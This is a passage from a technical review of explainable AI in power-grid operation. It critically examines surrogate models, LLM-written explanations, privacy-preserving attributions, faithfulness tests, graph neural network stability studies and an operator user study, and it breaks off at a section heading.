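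These speeds are good enough for a regulator, who has weeks. A regulator could even run the same calculation for hundreds of evenings and check whether one company's stations consistently needed larger changes than a competitor's. But the owner of a power station cannot change demand, and would probably rather know how much lower the bid should have been. Fritz and Bukhsh say their dispatch method could also compute this.

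The bigger obstacle is that the program leaves out rules that real operators follow. It has no N-1 criterion, and the scheduling version has no transmission lines. In the city example, the connection might consist of two 150 MW circuits, which the operator limits to a total of 150 MW because either could fail. A program without the N-1 criterion would allow 300 MW, so it could not explain why the northern plant was off. Fritz and Bukhsh also did not test the answers on regulators, owners or operators.

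If an energy supplier refuses a customer credit, a counterfactual of the learned model could show the customer what would have changed the result. Control-room operators could use counterfactuals as a list of possible remedies, provided that the changes are limited to actions the control room can take. They would still have to run each remedy through contingency analysis, because a change that clears a classifier's alarm may not make the grid secure.

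### Copying a classifier with a decision tree

An engineer who has to approve a security classifier needs to know more than what would have changed its output on one evening. One option is to train a simple surrogate model to imitate the classifier and then examine the surrogate. In Vidal and Ferry's notation, the surrogate g minimises L(g, h) + λR(g), where L measures how far g departs from the black-box model h, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much agreement to give up for simplicity. LIME fits a similar surrogate around a single case, whereas a global surrogate has to cover all cases.

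A decision tree can reproduce the alarm in the earlier example with two tests, whether load is high and whether the line is out. If it gives an alarm only when both are true, it matches the classifier in all eight combinations of load, wind and line. A tree fitted to these yes-or-no outputs doesn't show that, with high load and the line out, low wind raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.80.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, tried this on a simplified regional grid in China with 15 generators and 85 nodes. They simulated 2,000 cases, each with 515 inputs such as generator angles, voltages and loads, and kept a quarter of them for testing. They trained a neural network to predict whether the grid would remain stable after a fault. Then they trained a decision tree on the network's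 answers instead of the true outcomes, and measured how often the two agreed:

ρ = (number of cases in which the tree and the network give the same answer) / (number of all cases)

The network was right in 97.3% of cases and the tree in 75.0%, and they agreed in 76.1%. If three quarters of the cases were stable, a tree that classified every case as stable would also be right in 75%.

Wang and colleagues accept the tree's path through its questions as an explanation only where both models give the same answer. In the other 24% of cases the path leads to the opposite conclusion, so the engineer has no explanation. Disagreement is also a poor warning that the network is wrong. With only two possible answers, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, and the three percentages imply that this was the network about 97% of the time. They also imply that the tree repeated about 70% of the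 network's mistakes, and in those cases the engineer would see a path that leads to the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues changed both models to bring them closer together. They gave the tree extra inputs with a physical meaning, such as the sine of a generator's angle, and fitted it to the network's probabilities. They also penalised the network during training if the tree needed many questions to imitate it, and a heavier penalty produces a simpler network.

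| Weight of the penalty | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 97.1% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 86.9% | 84.6% | 97.4% |
| 100 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 99.1% |

In the last row, the models agree almost perfectly, but both are wrong more than half the time. Wang and colleagues prefer a weight of 1, which gives a good balance. At that weight, the network makes almost twice as many mistakes as it does with the lightest penalty, and the tree repeats about nine in ten of them. The tree is also nearly as accurate as the network, so a utility might ask why it needs the network.

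Some disagreement between a network and its surrogate tree may be unavoidable if the network is to be more useful than the tree. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports an average agreement of 89% on data from areas such as banking and intensive care, and calls perfect agreement undesirable because the network should be able to differ from the tree on difficult cases. In security assessment, though, the difficult cases are those close to instability, where an operator would most want a reason.

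A surrogate is therefore more useful to engineers than to control-room operators. It can give engineers a first idea of which quantities a classifier depends on and help them choose cases to simulate. A company could also include a tree in the technical documentation it gives a regulator, along with how often the tree agrees with the classifier, preferably calculated separately for stable and unstable cases. A control-room screen that shows the tree's path should hide it whenever the tree and the classifier disagree.

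### When a language model writes the explanation

Few people outside engineering can read a SHAP chart, and a customer or a judge can't be expected to learn how. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (July 2026), Nanduri, Hussain and Bui have a language model write the explanation. They first train a neural network to detect faults from six measurements, the current and voltage in each of a power line's three phases. The network is right in 99% of test cases. SHAP and LIME then estimate how much each input contributed to the network's outputs, and a program collects the information for the language model: the type of network, its prediction, the most important inputs in order, the direction of each input's influence, and two scores for the quality of the explanation.

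The language model's prompt is a fixed request for about five bulleted sentences in language suitable for "non-technical stakeholders". The sentences should cover what the plot shows, the main findings, the most important inputs, how the model being explained makes decisions, and any "concerning patterns or biases". The language model doesn't receive the plot itself.

The last two requests go beyond the data, because a ranked list of six inputs doesn't show how a neural network makes decisions or whether its training data is biased. A language model will usually write an answer anyway, based on what is commonly true of neural networks or power lines. The reader can't tell which sentences come from the SHAP values and which from general knowledge.

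The quality scores can mislead too. The first, which Nanduri and colleagues call fidelity, measures whether the SHAP contributions add up to the network's output. It was 1.00 for fault detection, but SHAP contributions add up almost by design, so the score would be high even for a useless network. The second measures repeatability by changing the input slightly and comparing the new SHAP values with the old ones. It was 0.998 for fault detection but only 0.719 for a second model, which predicts buildings' energy use. If the language model turns a score of 1.00 into "this explanation is highly reliable", a repair crew may conclude that the fault alarm is highly reliable too.

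People can also misread these numbers when they write about them. Nanduri and colleagues discuss a real fault that the network missed. The average output was 0.445, on a scale where 0 means no fault and 1 means a fault, and the six contributions (−0.21, +0.11, −0.11, −0.10, −0.07 and −0.07) bring it down to about zero, which is consistent with the network's answer. But the paper wrongly describes the contributions as seeming to point to a fault, and suggests that the explanation failed to capture how the network decided. Nanduri and colleagues did not test the sentences that their language model wrote.

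Other researchers have tested such texts, though not on power systems. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) shows a text about a student's predicted grades that gives one input the wrong value, reverses the influence of another and swaps two inputs in the ranking. To correct such errors, a second language model extracts each input's value, direction of influence and rank from the text. An ordinary program compares these with the SHAP table, and the first model rewrites the text to fix any mismatches. After three rounds, the best arrangement had reduced the number of texts with errors by 90%.

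This check would catch a sentence that said low wind reduced the risk when SHAP showed the opposite. It could not test the reason given in "low wind raised the risk because power had to come from further away", since the table contains no reasons. He and Martens also assume that the SHAP values describe the model correctly.

Language models may make these errors most often where an explanation would be most useful. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. The models made plausible-sounding statements that contradicted the SHAP values, and certain input values tended to trigger these statements. Something similar could happen on a grid. In the study by Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut, SHAP attributed an unexpected influence on frequency to nuclear output, which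 led the researchers to look for a reason. If a language model had replaced that result with the expected one, they would have lost the clue.

Van den Bulck and colleagues also found that when they disclosed attributes such as sex or race to the language models, some groups received less explanation or a more negative description. This matters when suppliers refuse credit to customers. Those customers are probably the best audience for written explanations, because they can use a few clear sentences and usually have no training in statistics. The supplier would have to check the text against the numbers and leave out personal attributes that the decision did not use. In a control room, a program could insert the three largest contributions into a fixed sentence, which would be duller but would rule out invented causes. For a court, the company should keep the SHAP table, the prompt and the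 version of the language model, since the text alone is weak evidence of what the black-box model did.

### Explaining household demand without exposing households

An explanation can also reveal private information. A distribution company may want to know which appliances cause a neighbourhood's evening peak, but a detailed answer for one household could show when the family is at home and when it does the washing. In *HXAI* (October 2026), Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues propose a way to share the general pattern without the details.

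Each household has a protected computer called a private data box. It forecasts the household's demand from its appliance readings and calculates a SHAP value for each appliance. It then multiplies each value by the appliance's consumption and adds up the results over time. Unlike ordinary SHAP values, these products don't add up to the difference between the forecast and the average. The household can see its own results in full. Before anything leaves the home, the box adds random noise to the total for each appliance, and the company receives only the sum over all the households in the zone.

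The noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution with an average size of ΔS/ε. ΔS is the most that the totals could change if the household's data were different at one point in time, and ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. Because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, much of it cancels out when the company adds up many households. Each question uses up part of the budget, and the box stops answering when the budget runs out, because otherwise the company could repeat a question many times and average the noise away.

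In a simulated negotiation, a household starts with a privacy budget (ε) of 0.16, which makes its explanation almost useless to the company. It ends up at 6.73, perhaps in return for a discount. This makes the noise about 42 times smaller and weakens the household's privacy considerably. Under the standard definition of this kind of privacy, changing one point in the household's data can make any particular answer at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is about 1.2 for a budget of 0.16, so the answer reveals very little, but more than 800 for a budget of 6.73. The guarantee also covers only single points in time, not the weeks of data in which a family's habits show up.

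Sengupta and colleagues tested how much the noise changes explanations on three public datasets. On a dataset of household appliances, the ranking of inputs hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.99 in the best configuration. On another, with about two million readings of household power, the best configuration reached only about 0.42, although the overall pattern of contributions stayed close to the original. In such a case, a company could probably trust the largest contributor but not the order of the rest. Adding noise centrally instead lowered the rank correlation to 0.17 on the same data.

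The complete system has run only on simulated data from 50 households with seven appliances each. It identified washing machines as a major contributor to the peak. Sengupta and colleagues then simulated a 20% bill discount for households that bought an efficient machine. In the simulation, 20 of the 50 households bought one, and the predicted peak prices fell. A real company would need a trial to find out whether washing machines cause the peak in its area and how many customers would accept the offer.

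The proposal could help planners at distribution companies, who need to know about neighbourhoods rather than individual homes, and households that want to see what drives their own demand. It would be less useful in a dispute, because the design keeps the original readings inside the homes, and a regulator checking the reasons for a new tariff could not recompute the explanation from them.

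## Experiments on whether explanations match the model and the physics

An explanation can be wrong about the model, for example by naming low wind as the main reason for an alarm that depended on high load. It can also accurately describe a model that has learned something false about the grid. Engineers need to tell these cases apart, because a better explanation method fixes the first problem and only a better model fixes the second. Researchers check for the first problem by changing the model's inputs and watching its output, but they need cases with a known physical answer to check for the second.

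### How researchers test an explanation

In a deletion test, the researcher resets the inputs to ordinary values one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. In the earlier example, the classifier put the risk at 0.80, and SHAP ranked high load first, the line outage second and low wind third. Resetting them in that order lowers the output to 0.25, then 0.15, then 0.10. The reverse order gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The usual score is the area under the curve of output against the share of inputs reset, and lower is better. SHAP's order scores 0.28 and the reverse scores 0.45. The average over all six orders is 0.37, so SHAP's ranking does better than a random one does on average.

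An insertion test instead starts with every input at its ordinary value and restores the most important ones first. The output should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. SHAP's order gives outputs of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80, with an area of 0.45.

Both tests depend on what replaces a deleted input. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) replaces each one with its average in the training data and compares the result with those from 20 random orderings of the inputs. But 43 of the 47 inputs are yes-or-no variables, and no real shipment has a value such as 0.03 for one of them. The equivalent on a grid would be a line that is 3% out of service. A model's output may change because such a case is unrealistic, even if the deleted input matters little.

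*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes a related test for graph neural networks, which process a grid as a set of nodes joined by lines. The explanation is a part of the grid. It is sufficient if changes elsewhere hardly affect the model's output, and necessary if changes inside it affect the output. The faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the sufficiency and necessity scores, so an explanation scores zero if it fails completely on either.

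For repeatability, Nanduri and colleagues compare SHAP values from before and after a slight change in the input. Their score is

1 − (average distance between the old and new SHAP values) / (average size of the old SHAP values)

The 0.719 for buildings' energy use therefore means that the attributions changed by about 28% of their size. Other researchers retrain the model and compare the new ranking with the old one. A low score doesn't always mean the explanation is flawed, because if the model's output changes abruptly near a certain load, a faithful explanation has to change there too. An explanation can also be perfectly repeatable but often wrong, as it would be if it always named load first.

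Researchers also check whether different explanation methods agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two methods that use the same unsuitable baseline can produce the same error. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because integrated gradients and SHAP can assign different amounts of credit to the same inputs even when both are computed correctly.

Finally, researchers can compare an explanation with a known answer. This method suits power systems because engineers know the equations of the grid and can simulate faults. But since the explanation describes the model rather than the grid itself, a mismatch may come from an error in either the explanation or the model.

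Many researchers skip these tests. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do RUL explanations hold up?* that papers on models that predict the remaining life of jet engines add SHAP or similar charts without checking whether deleting the highlighted readings changes the prediction, or whether a little sensor noise greatly changes the ranking.

### A stability model that relied on node type

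In *Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment*, Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in work on graph neural networks for power systems. The researchers, most of them at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, wanted to know whether explanations describe such a network correctly and whether the network's behaviour fits the physics.

They began with a problem that has a known answer. They trained a network on 1,000 simulated cases of a 39-node test grid to predict the active power at each node, which follows the equation

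Pᵢ = Σⱼ VᵢVⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

Here V is the voltage level, θ is the voltage angle, and G and B describe the line between nodes i and j. The power at a node therefore depends only on the voltages and angles at that node and its direct neighbours. Reactive power does not appear in the equation, but the researchers included it as an input to the network, along with a dummy input made by shuffling the reactive power values between cases.

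At one node examined closely, integrated gradients ranked the voltage angle first, gave the dummy input no credit and credited only the node and its direct neighbours, as the equation requires. Over all nodes, five gradient-based methods and a Shapley method gave the dummy input almost no credit, but all six ranked the real reactive power first.

Sadric and colleagues conclude that the network used reactive power as a shortcut because it rises and falls with active power (correlation 0.72). If so, the explanations were faithful to a network that had learned a statistical pattern instead of the equation. This is plausible, but the equation can't confirm it because it doesn't describe what the network does. Retraining the network without reactive power would be a more direct test. The dummy check is easy to pass, since shuffled values don't help a network predict.

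The main experiment concerned fault ride-through, the ability of equipment to keep operating within its voltage and frequency limits after a fault. The data came from 1,000 artificial grids of 70 to 80 nodes that ran entirely on renewable power. Their generators were connected through inverters, the electronic devices that link solar panels, wind turbines and batteries to the grid. For each node, the model had to predict the share of 1,000 simulated post-fault states in which the whole grid stayed within its limits. Producing the data took about 50,000 hours of processor time, so a model that predicts this share in milliseconds would be useful.

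The explanation methods agreed that the network relied mainly on node type (inverter or load). They gave the second-most weight to a time constant that sets how an inverter's control responds, and almost none to the power at the node and the properties of its lines. No equation gives the right answer here, so the researchers retrained the network with different inputs. The table shows some results from their appendix. R² is the share of the variation that a model predicts.

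| Data on each node | Data on lines | Layout of the grid | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine inputs | Yes | Yes | 0.97 |
| Node type only | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| Only whether it is an inverter | No | Yes | 0.81 |
| Three continuous inputs, such as power | Yes | Yes | 0.02 |
| All nine inputs (decision-tree model) | No | No | 0.63 |

These results support the explanations, because the network could predict almost nothing without node type and the time constant. The paper states that node type alone gives an R² of 0.90, but the network in that test also received the grid's layout and five measurements for each line. The figure of 0.02 comes from tests with only three of the five continuous node inputs.

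The paper's "skill score" also makes models without the layout look worse than they are. They score at most 0.03, compared with 0.90 for the best network. The score is (R² − R₀²)/(1 − R₀²), where R₀² is the R² of a simple linear regression on the same node data. The published figures imply that this regression had an R² of about 0.62. So a model without the layout could predict well over half of the variation, and the graph network added most of the rest.

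Sadric and colleagues argue that relying on node type makes physical sense, because inverters and loads obey different equations. In the simulations, a longer time constant also made inverters more stable. The network's predictions also depended on a node's surroundings. In the test grids, 84% of the neighbours of the least stable loads were inverters, and 77% of the neighbours of the most stable inverters were loads. For these unusual nodes, the direct neighbours had higher attributions than the node itself.

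A control-room operator would still get little from such an explanation. The type of equipment at a node doesn't change from one night to the next, so it can't explain why tonight is more dangerous. An engineer could learn more, because a faithful explanation that points mainly to node type suggests the model may not respond enough when load or generation changes. The engineer should check this and perhaps retrain the model on many operating states of the same grid.

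Treating the explanation as a finding about the grid itself would be a mistake. Chowdhury and Li report that power-system studies often interpret inputs with high explanation scores as critical parts of the system. In the 39-node test, that interpretation would have implied that reactive power is the main determinant of active power, which contradicts the equation.

The methods didn't always agree. One gradient method, guided backpropagation, reversed the signs for inverters and loads, so a reader would have concluded that inverters raised the predicted stability. GNNExplainer, the most widely used method for graph networks, matched the others only with one combination of settings. Its results varied with other settings, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. If an engineer adjusts a method until it agrees with the others, that agreement isn't independent confirmation.

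### Removing lines to help the weakest node

Sadric and colleagues then used the network to search for remedies, as a counterfactual explanation would. In each of 150 test grids, they found the node with the lowest predicted stability, removed each line in turn and recalculated. They accepted a removal only if the grid stayed connected, its lowest predicted stability did not fall, and no node's predicted stability fell by more than 0.05. They then chose the accepted removal that most raised the weakest node's predicted stability, and the average rise was about 45%. Removing a line can improve actual stability in some grids, an effect called Braess's paradox.

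But the 45% is a prediction, and the researchers did not simulate the altered grids to check it. Simulation would take several hours per grid, and they present the search as a way to choose candidates for it. The true gain is probably smaller, because a program that picks the highest of many uncertain predictions tends to pick one that is too high. For example, if ten removals would each raise stability by 20% and the network's estimates range from 5% to 40%, the program will choose the removal estimated at 40%.

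The network's accuracy also varied among unusual nodes. Its mean squared error for the most stable inverters was about nine times its error for all inverters. According to the paper's main text, the least stable loads were also harder to predict, but in the appendix the best network's error for them is less than half its error for all loads. Neither figure measures the network's accuracy on a grid with a line removed.

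The three conditions also leave out overloads, so a planner would have to run contingency analysis as well as the dynamic simulation. The search could still save time, since the planner could simulate only the best few removals.

### Which lines fail in a cascade

*PowerGraph* (Varbella, Amara and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with known answers for a different problem, cascading failures, in which one outage overloads other lines and they trip in turn. It contains simulations of such failures on three standard test grids and a 29-node model of the British transmission grid. The number of cases ranges from 21,500 for the 24-node grid to 122,500 for the 118-node grid. Each case combines a state of the grid with an initial outage, and a neural network has to predict whether customers will lose power.

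Varbella and colleagues treat the lines that trip after the initial outage as the correct explanation. They give each explanation method two scores, one for how well its chosen lines match the tripped ones and one for how much those lines affect the neural network's prediction. Sadric and colleagues report that gradient-based methods were the most faithful, and that the explanations reflected how the neural network produced its predictions more than what people would regard as the cause.

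Keeping these scores separate is useful because the tripped lines may not explain why the network predicted a loss of power. The network makes its prediction before the cascade, and it might correctly predict trouble from high demand in one area without identifying the lines that will trip. An explanation that named the demand would then be faithful but score badly against the tripped lines. These lines are known only after the cascade, and *Physics-Aware Random Walk Fingerprints for Scalable Power Grid Graph Classification* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a new classifier, excludes them from that classifier's inputs.

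A system operator might still prefer the list of tripped lines. Varbella and colleagues hope explanations could identify the lines responsible for a cascade and so show operators where the grid is most vulnerable. For that purpose, how well an explanation matches the tripped lines matters more than how faithful it is to the model, though the operator could also get the list by running the simulation.

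The known answers also cover only some of the cases in which customers lose power. The rest involve no cascade, so they have no tripped lines to serve as an explanation. On the 39-node grid, 8.4% of all cases are of this kind, while only 0.55%, about 150 cases, have both a cascade and a loss of power. A method's score on that grid therefore covers about one in sixteen of the cases in which customers lose power.

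### Finding a disturbance in a voltage wave

Power-quality monitors detect disturbances in the voltage wave, such as sags (short dips), interruptions and harmonics (distortions at multiples of the grid's frequency). These can make sensitive equipment malfunction or protective relays operate wrongly. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, explained a neural network that distinguishes 15 kinds of disturbance from a normal wave and classifies 98% of test cases correctly. They generated each disturbed wave by computer along with a clean version, so they knew exactly which part was disturbed.

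One study starts with a method called occlusion, which sets one cycle of the wave to zero, measures how much the network's probability falls, then moves along by an eighth of a cycle and repeats. The study also applies this method to 100 slightly altered versions of the network, which are about as accurate as the original. The versions don't always rely on the same evidence. For example, three of them correctly recognised a wave that contained both flicker and a sag, but their explanations highlighted different parts of it. The results can be averaged, or summarised more cautiously with the 5th percentile, which gives a moment in the wave a high score only if nearly all versions do.

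Chen and colleagues compared these methods with LIME and Kernel SHAP on 300 waves. In the table, "inside" is the share of total importance that falls within the disturbed part of the wave. "Overlap" is the time covered by both the most important moments and the disturbed part, divided by the time covered by either. The last column is the rank correlation between the importance of each stretch of the wave and the drop in probability when only that stretch is set to zero.

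| Method | Inside | Overlap | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.294 | 0.450 | 0.220 |
| Average of 100 versions | 0.669 | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.461 | 0.159 |
| 5th percentile of 100 versions | 0.688 | 0.718 | 0.294 | 0.453 | 0.167 |
| LIME | 0.754 | 0.639 | 0.293 | 0.451 | 0.052 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.635 | 0.621 | 0.338 | 0.457 | 0.025 |

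Chen and colleagues conclude that occlusion-based methods are clearly the most faithful. The average of 100 versions has the best deletion and insertion scores, but ordinary occlusion scores about the same as LIME on both and worse than Kernel SHAP on insertion. The large difference is in the last column, where occlusion has an advantage because the test is almost the same calculation.

The methods also used different amounts of computing. LIME and Kernel SHAP used 128 altered waves each, while the 100-version method ran the network 7,400 times. Ordinary occlusion needed 74 runs, so it is the fairer comparison with LIME and Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP might have done better with more altered waves.

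The averages hide large differences between kinds of disturbance. Eight of the 15 kinds, including harmonics and flicker, affect nearly the whole wave, so almost any explanation would get an "inside" score close to 1. In the larger test of 7,500 waves, ordinary occlusion averaged only about 0.30 on the other seven kinds. It scored 0.58 for sags but 0.03 for notches and spikes, which are much shorter than the cycle that the method sets to zero.

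Occlusion also has a weakness with interruptions, where the voltage is already close to zero, so setting it to zero changes very little. The network may depend heavily on that stretch of the wave, but occlusion can't detect this, and neither can the deletion test, which uses the same replacement value. The "inside" score was 0.34 for ordinary occlusion, and using many versions of the network made the score slightly worse.

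When Chen and colleagues added noise to the waves, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 50%, and with the strongest noise to 12%. The "inside" score of the cautious summary fell only from 0.67 to 0.60, so the average explanation still looked reasonable while the network was usually wrong. Each explanation showed the evidence for the true disturbance, even when the network gave a different answer. It therefore didn't explain the network's mistakes, and an engineer in the field couldn't produce it without knowing the true disturbance.

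Disagreement between the 100 versions could still serve as a warning. It increased with noise, and it separated real recordings from artificial waves better than the uncertainty of the network's prediction did (a score of 0.73 against 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than guessing). For waves at the wrong frequency, 47 or 52 hertz, the network's uncertainty scored 0.73 to 0.80 and the disagreement scored close to 0.5. A company that wanted to detect unfamiliar data would probably need both measures, and would have to test them on more than the 104 stretches of real recordings in this study.

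### Different reasons for the same output

An explanation can change even if the model and the case stay the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of a person who is refused a loan. One run of SHAP lists the size of the loan, existing credit and the length of the loan as the main reasons. A second run on the same decision lists savings, the state of the person's current account and credit history instead.

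The difference comes from sampling. To save time, users often draw only 100 random background cases to fill in the absent inputs, and SHAP usually samples the combinations of inputs too. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each prediction, with different background cases each time, and compared every pair of runs. They tested five types of model on credit, income and diabetes data.

The runs looked almost identical when compared by the numerical distance between their attributions, but their three highest-ranked inputs were less consistent. With one type of neural network, the top-three lists differed by more than a reference level in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the data. The researchers derived this reference level from randomly disturbed rankings. Even the first-ranked input differed in 43% of comparisons on the largest credit dataset, though it kept its place in about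 96% of runs on the two smallest datasets.

The two measures differ because inputs often have attributions of similar size. If load gets 0.21 and a line outage 0.20 in one run, and the values swap in the next, the "main reason" changes even though the numbers hardly do. This matters for a notice or a screen that lists only the top reasons. Explanations also varied when the model was confident in its prediction, and on the largest credit dataset they sometimes varied more than those of uncertain predictions.

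Better sampling helped only in part. Choosing more representative background cases reduced the disagreement about the first-ranked input from 43% to 32%. K-means, which replaces the background cases with a few typical ones, gives much the same answer every time. But with decision trees on the same credit data, its top three inputs differed from those calculated with the full background data by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons. For random sampling, the figure was 6%. A utility that chose K-means for its repeatability might therefore get the same misleading answer each time.

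These percentages may not carry over to grid models. Some grid studies also avoid sampling by calculating every combination, as in the study of TransnetBW's load forecasts. Where sampling is necessary, Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. This can be slow, since explaining 9,000 credit cases once took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. A control room could more easily repeat the runs for one important alarm, and show two inputs as joint first if their order keeps changing between runs.

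### Why faithfulness tests disagree

In the power-quality study, LIME came first on one measure and next to last on three others. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such conflicts can arise even without measurement error. They construct a model with four inputs that gives one case a score of 20. Returning one input at a time to its baseline lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations of that score.

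| Attributions to the four inputs | Error in predicting single changes | Score with only the top two inputs | Score without the top two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

Each of the three explanations does best on a different published measure of faithfulness. The first is best at predicting what happens when one input changes. The second is best at choosing two inputs that support the score by themselves, since those two alone keep it at 7. The third is best at choosing two inputs that the score depends on, since removing them lowers it to 1.

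Shanklin and colleagues examine eight measures of faithfulness and find that they test different claims. Some test whether the attributions predict changes in the output. Others test whether the output changes when the important inputs do, or whether it stays the same when only those inputs remain. Calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify which claim is meant, so the choice of test has to depend on how people will use the explanation.

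American lenders must give reasons to people they refuse, under a rule that can also apply to utilities. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by their Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the applicant would not learn from the notice that it mattered.

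Testing one change at a time is not always better. If the 4 points applied when *either* problem was present, correcting only one would change nothing, so the test would attribute none of the points to either problem. The choice of baseline also matters. Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because that comparison is closest to the question of why the lender refused.

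A control-room operator looking for a remedy needs to know what happens when particular inputs change. An engineer who wants to know which few measurements are enough to trigger an alarm should test whether the model still raises it when given only those measurements. A vendor that advertises a "faithfulness score" should therefore state which test produced the score and what values replaced the missing inputs.

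### What the scores leave out

These tests compare an explanation with a model or a simulation and don't require anyone to read it. Varbella and colleagues prefer marking lines on the grid to writing text because they consider it more intuitive for transmission experts. They may be right, but a deletion score doesn't measure whether the marked lines help an expert understand the danger sooner or choose a better response.

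A high score can also come from cases where people need little help. In the power-quality study, occlusion located sags fairly well, but an engineer can usually see a sag in the waveform. Occlusion did worst on notches and spikes, which are easier to overlook. To find out whether the method is worth buying, a utility would have to test it with engineers on difficult waveforms.

The 100-version explanation takes about 13 seconds on an ordinary processor, and ordinary occlusion takes about an eighth of a second. Either is fast enough for an engineer reviewing yesterday's disturbances. In a control room, 13 seconds might be acceptable for one alarm but not for 50 at once.

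## Studies of people who use these tools

Researchers who test explanations on people first have to decide what counts as help. Studies define it very differently, and readers can mistake a good questionnaire result for evidence that people made better decisions.

### Liking, understanding, trust, reliance and decisions

Suppose a classifier predicts that the grid would not survive the loss of a certain line, and the screen shows an explanation beside the warning. Control-room operators may like the explanation because it is clear and well laid out. They understand it if they can use it, for example to predict how the warning would change if load fell. They trust the classifier if they are willing to act on its output. Their reliance is appropriate if they follow the classifier when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The explanation improves their decisions if the grid ends up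 safer, or cheaper to run, than it would have been without it.

A questionnaire is enough to measure whether people like and trust a tool. To measure their understanding, a study needs questions with right and wrong answers. It must include some wrong outputs to test whether people rely on the tool appropriately, and a comparison group to test whether the tool improves their decisions.

One of these outcomes can rise while another falls. In the invented figures below, a tool gives 100 recommendations, 90 of them are right, and overruling a right one always leads to a bad decision.

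| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 90 | 80 | 88 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled, out of 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Good decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 89 |

The explanations lead to five more good decisions, and the operators would probably report more trust. But the operators also follow nine wrong recommendations instead of six. If following a wrong recommendation could cause a blackout, and following a correct one only saves some switching, the company would be better off without the explanations. A study that reported only the average number of good decisions would not show this.

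### The GridOptions evaluation at TenneT

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) evaluated GridOptions, the congestion tool in TenneT's control room, in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. All eight people who used the tool at the time took part, and all were senior operators. In individual sessions in the control room, they filled in a questionnaire about trust and then worked through 11 small tasks with the tool. The researchers recorded whether they completed each task alone, completed it with help or failed.

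The researchers brought back three of the eight for a second session, choosing two who had done very well in the first and one who had done less well. The three worked freely on a few broader tasks while the researchers recorded them, and then rated the tool's usability and their own workload.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the small tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
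| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the way of working the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Similarity between operators' ways of working | 99.3 | 3 |

"Performance" here means how well the operators navigated the software. None of the eight failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and the other two needed help more often. The paper gives a standard deviation of 6.1 points, but that is too low if the four who needed no help scored 100, because an average of 90 would then imply a standard deviation of at least 10.

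The operators had little experience with AI tools. In the trust questionnaire, they were neutral about relying on AI, though they thought it could help them in their work. They differed in how much transparency they needed, even though all eight had the same job, so a single explanation screen would probably give some of them too much information and others too little.

The usability and workload scores come from only three people, two of whom the researchers had picked for their skill. A workload of zero also seems unlikely on ordinary shifts, when the phone rings and other lines need attention. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ in a more stressful situation. They also had an interest in the outcome, since Viebahn works for TenneT and was lead author of the 2024 paper that presented the tool.

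The most important omission is that the test included no case in which GridOptions gave poor advice, so it could not show whether the operators would have noticed. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest including such a case in future tests. The evaluation was also a snapshot, so it could not detect whether operators gradually start accepting answers unchecked, as NERC warns they might.

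The evaluation measured how much grid operators liked and trusted the tool. It touched on understanding, because the operators could find the overloaded lines and the proposed switching actions, but it did not test whether they could predict when the tool would do badly. It also did not measure whether they relied on the tool appropriately or made better decisions with it. The earlier finding that simple switching strategies could reduce congestion does not show that operators choose better strategies with the tool than without it.

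### Evidence for and against several options

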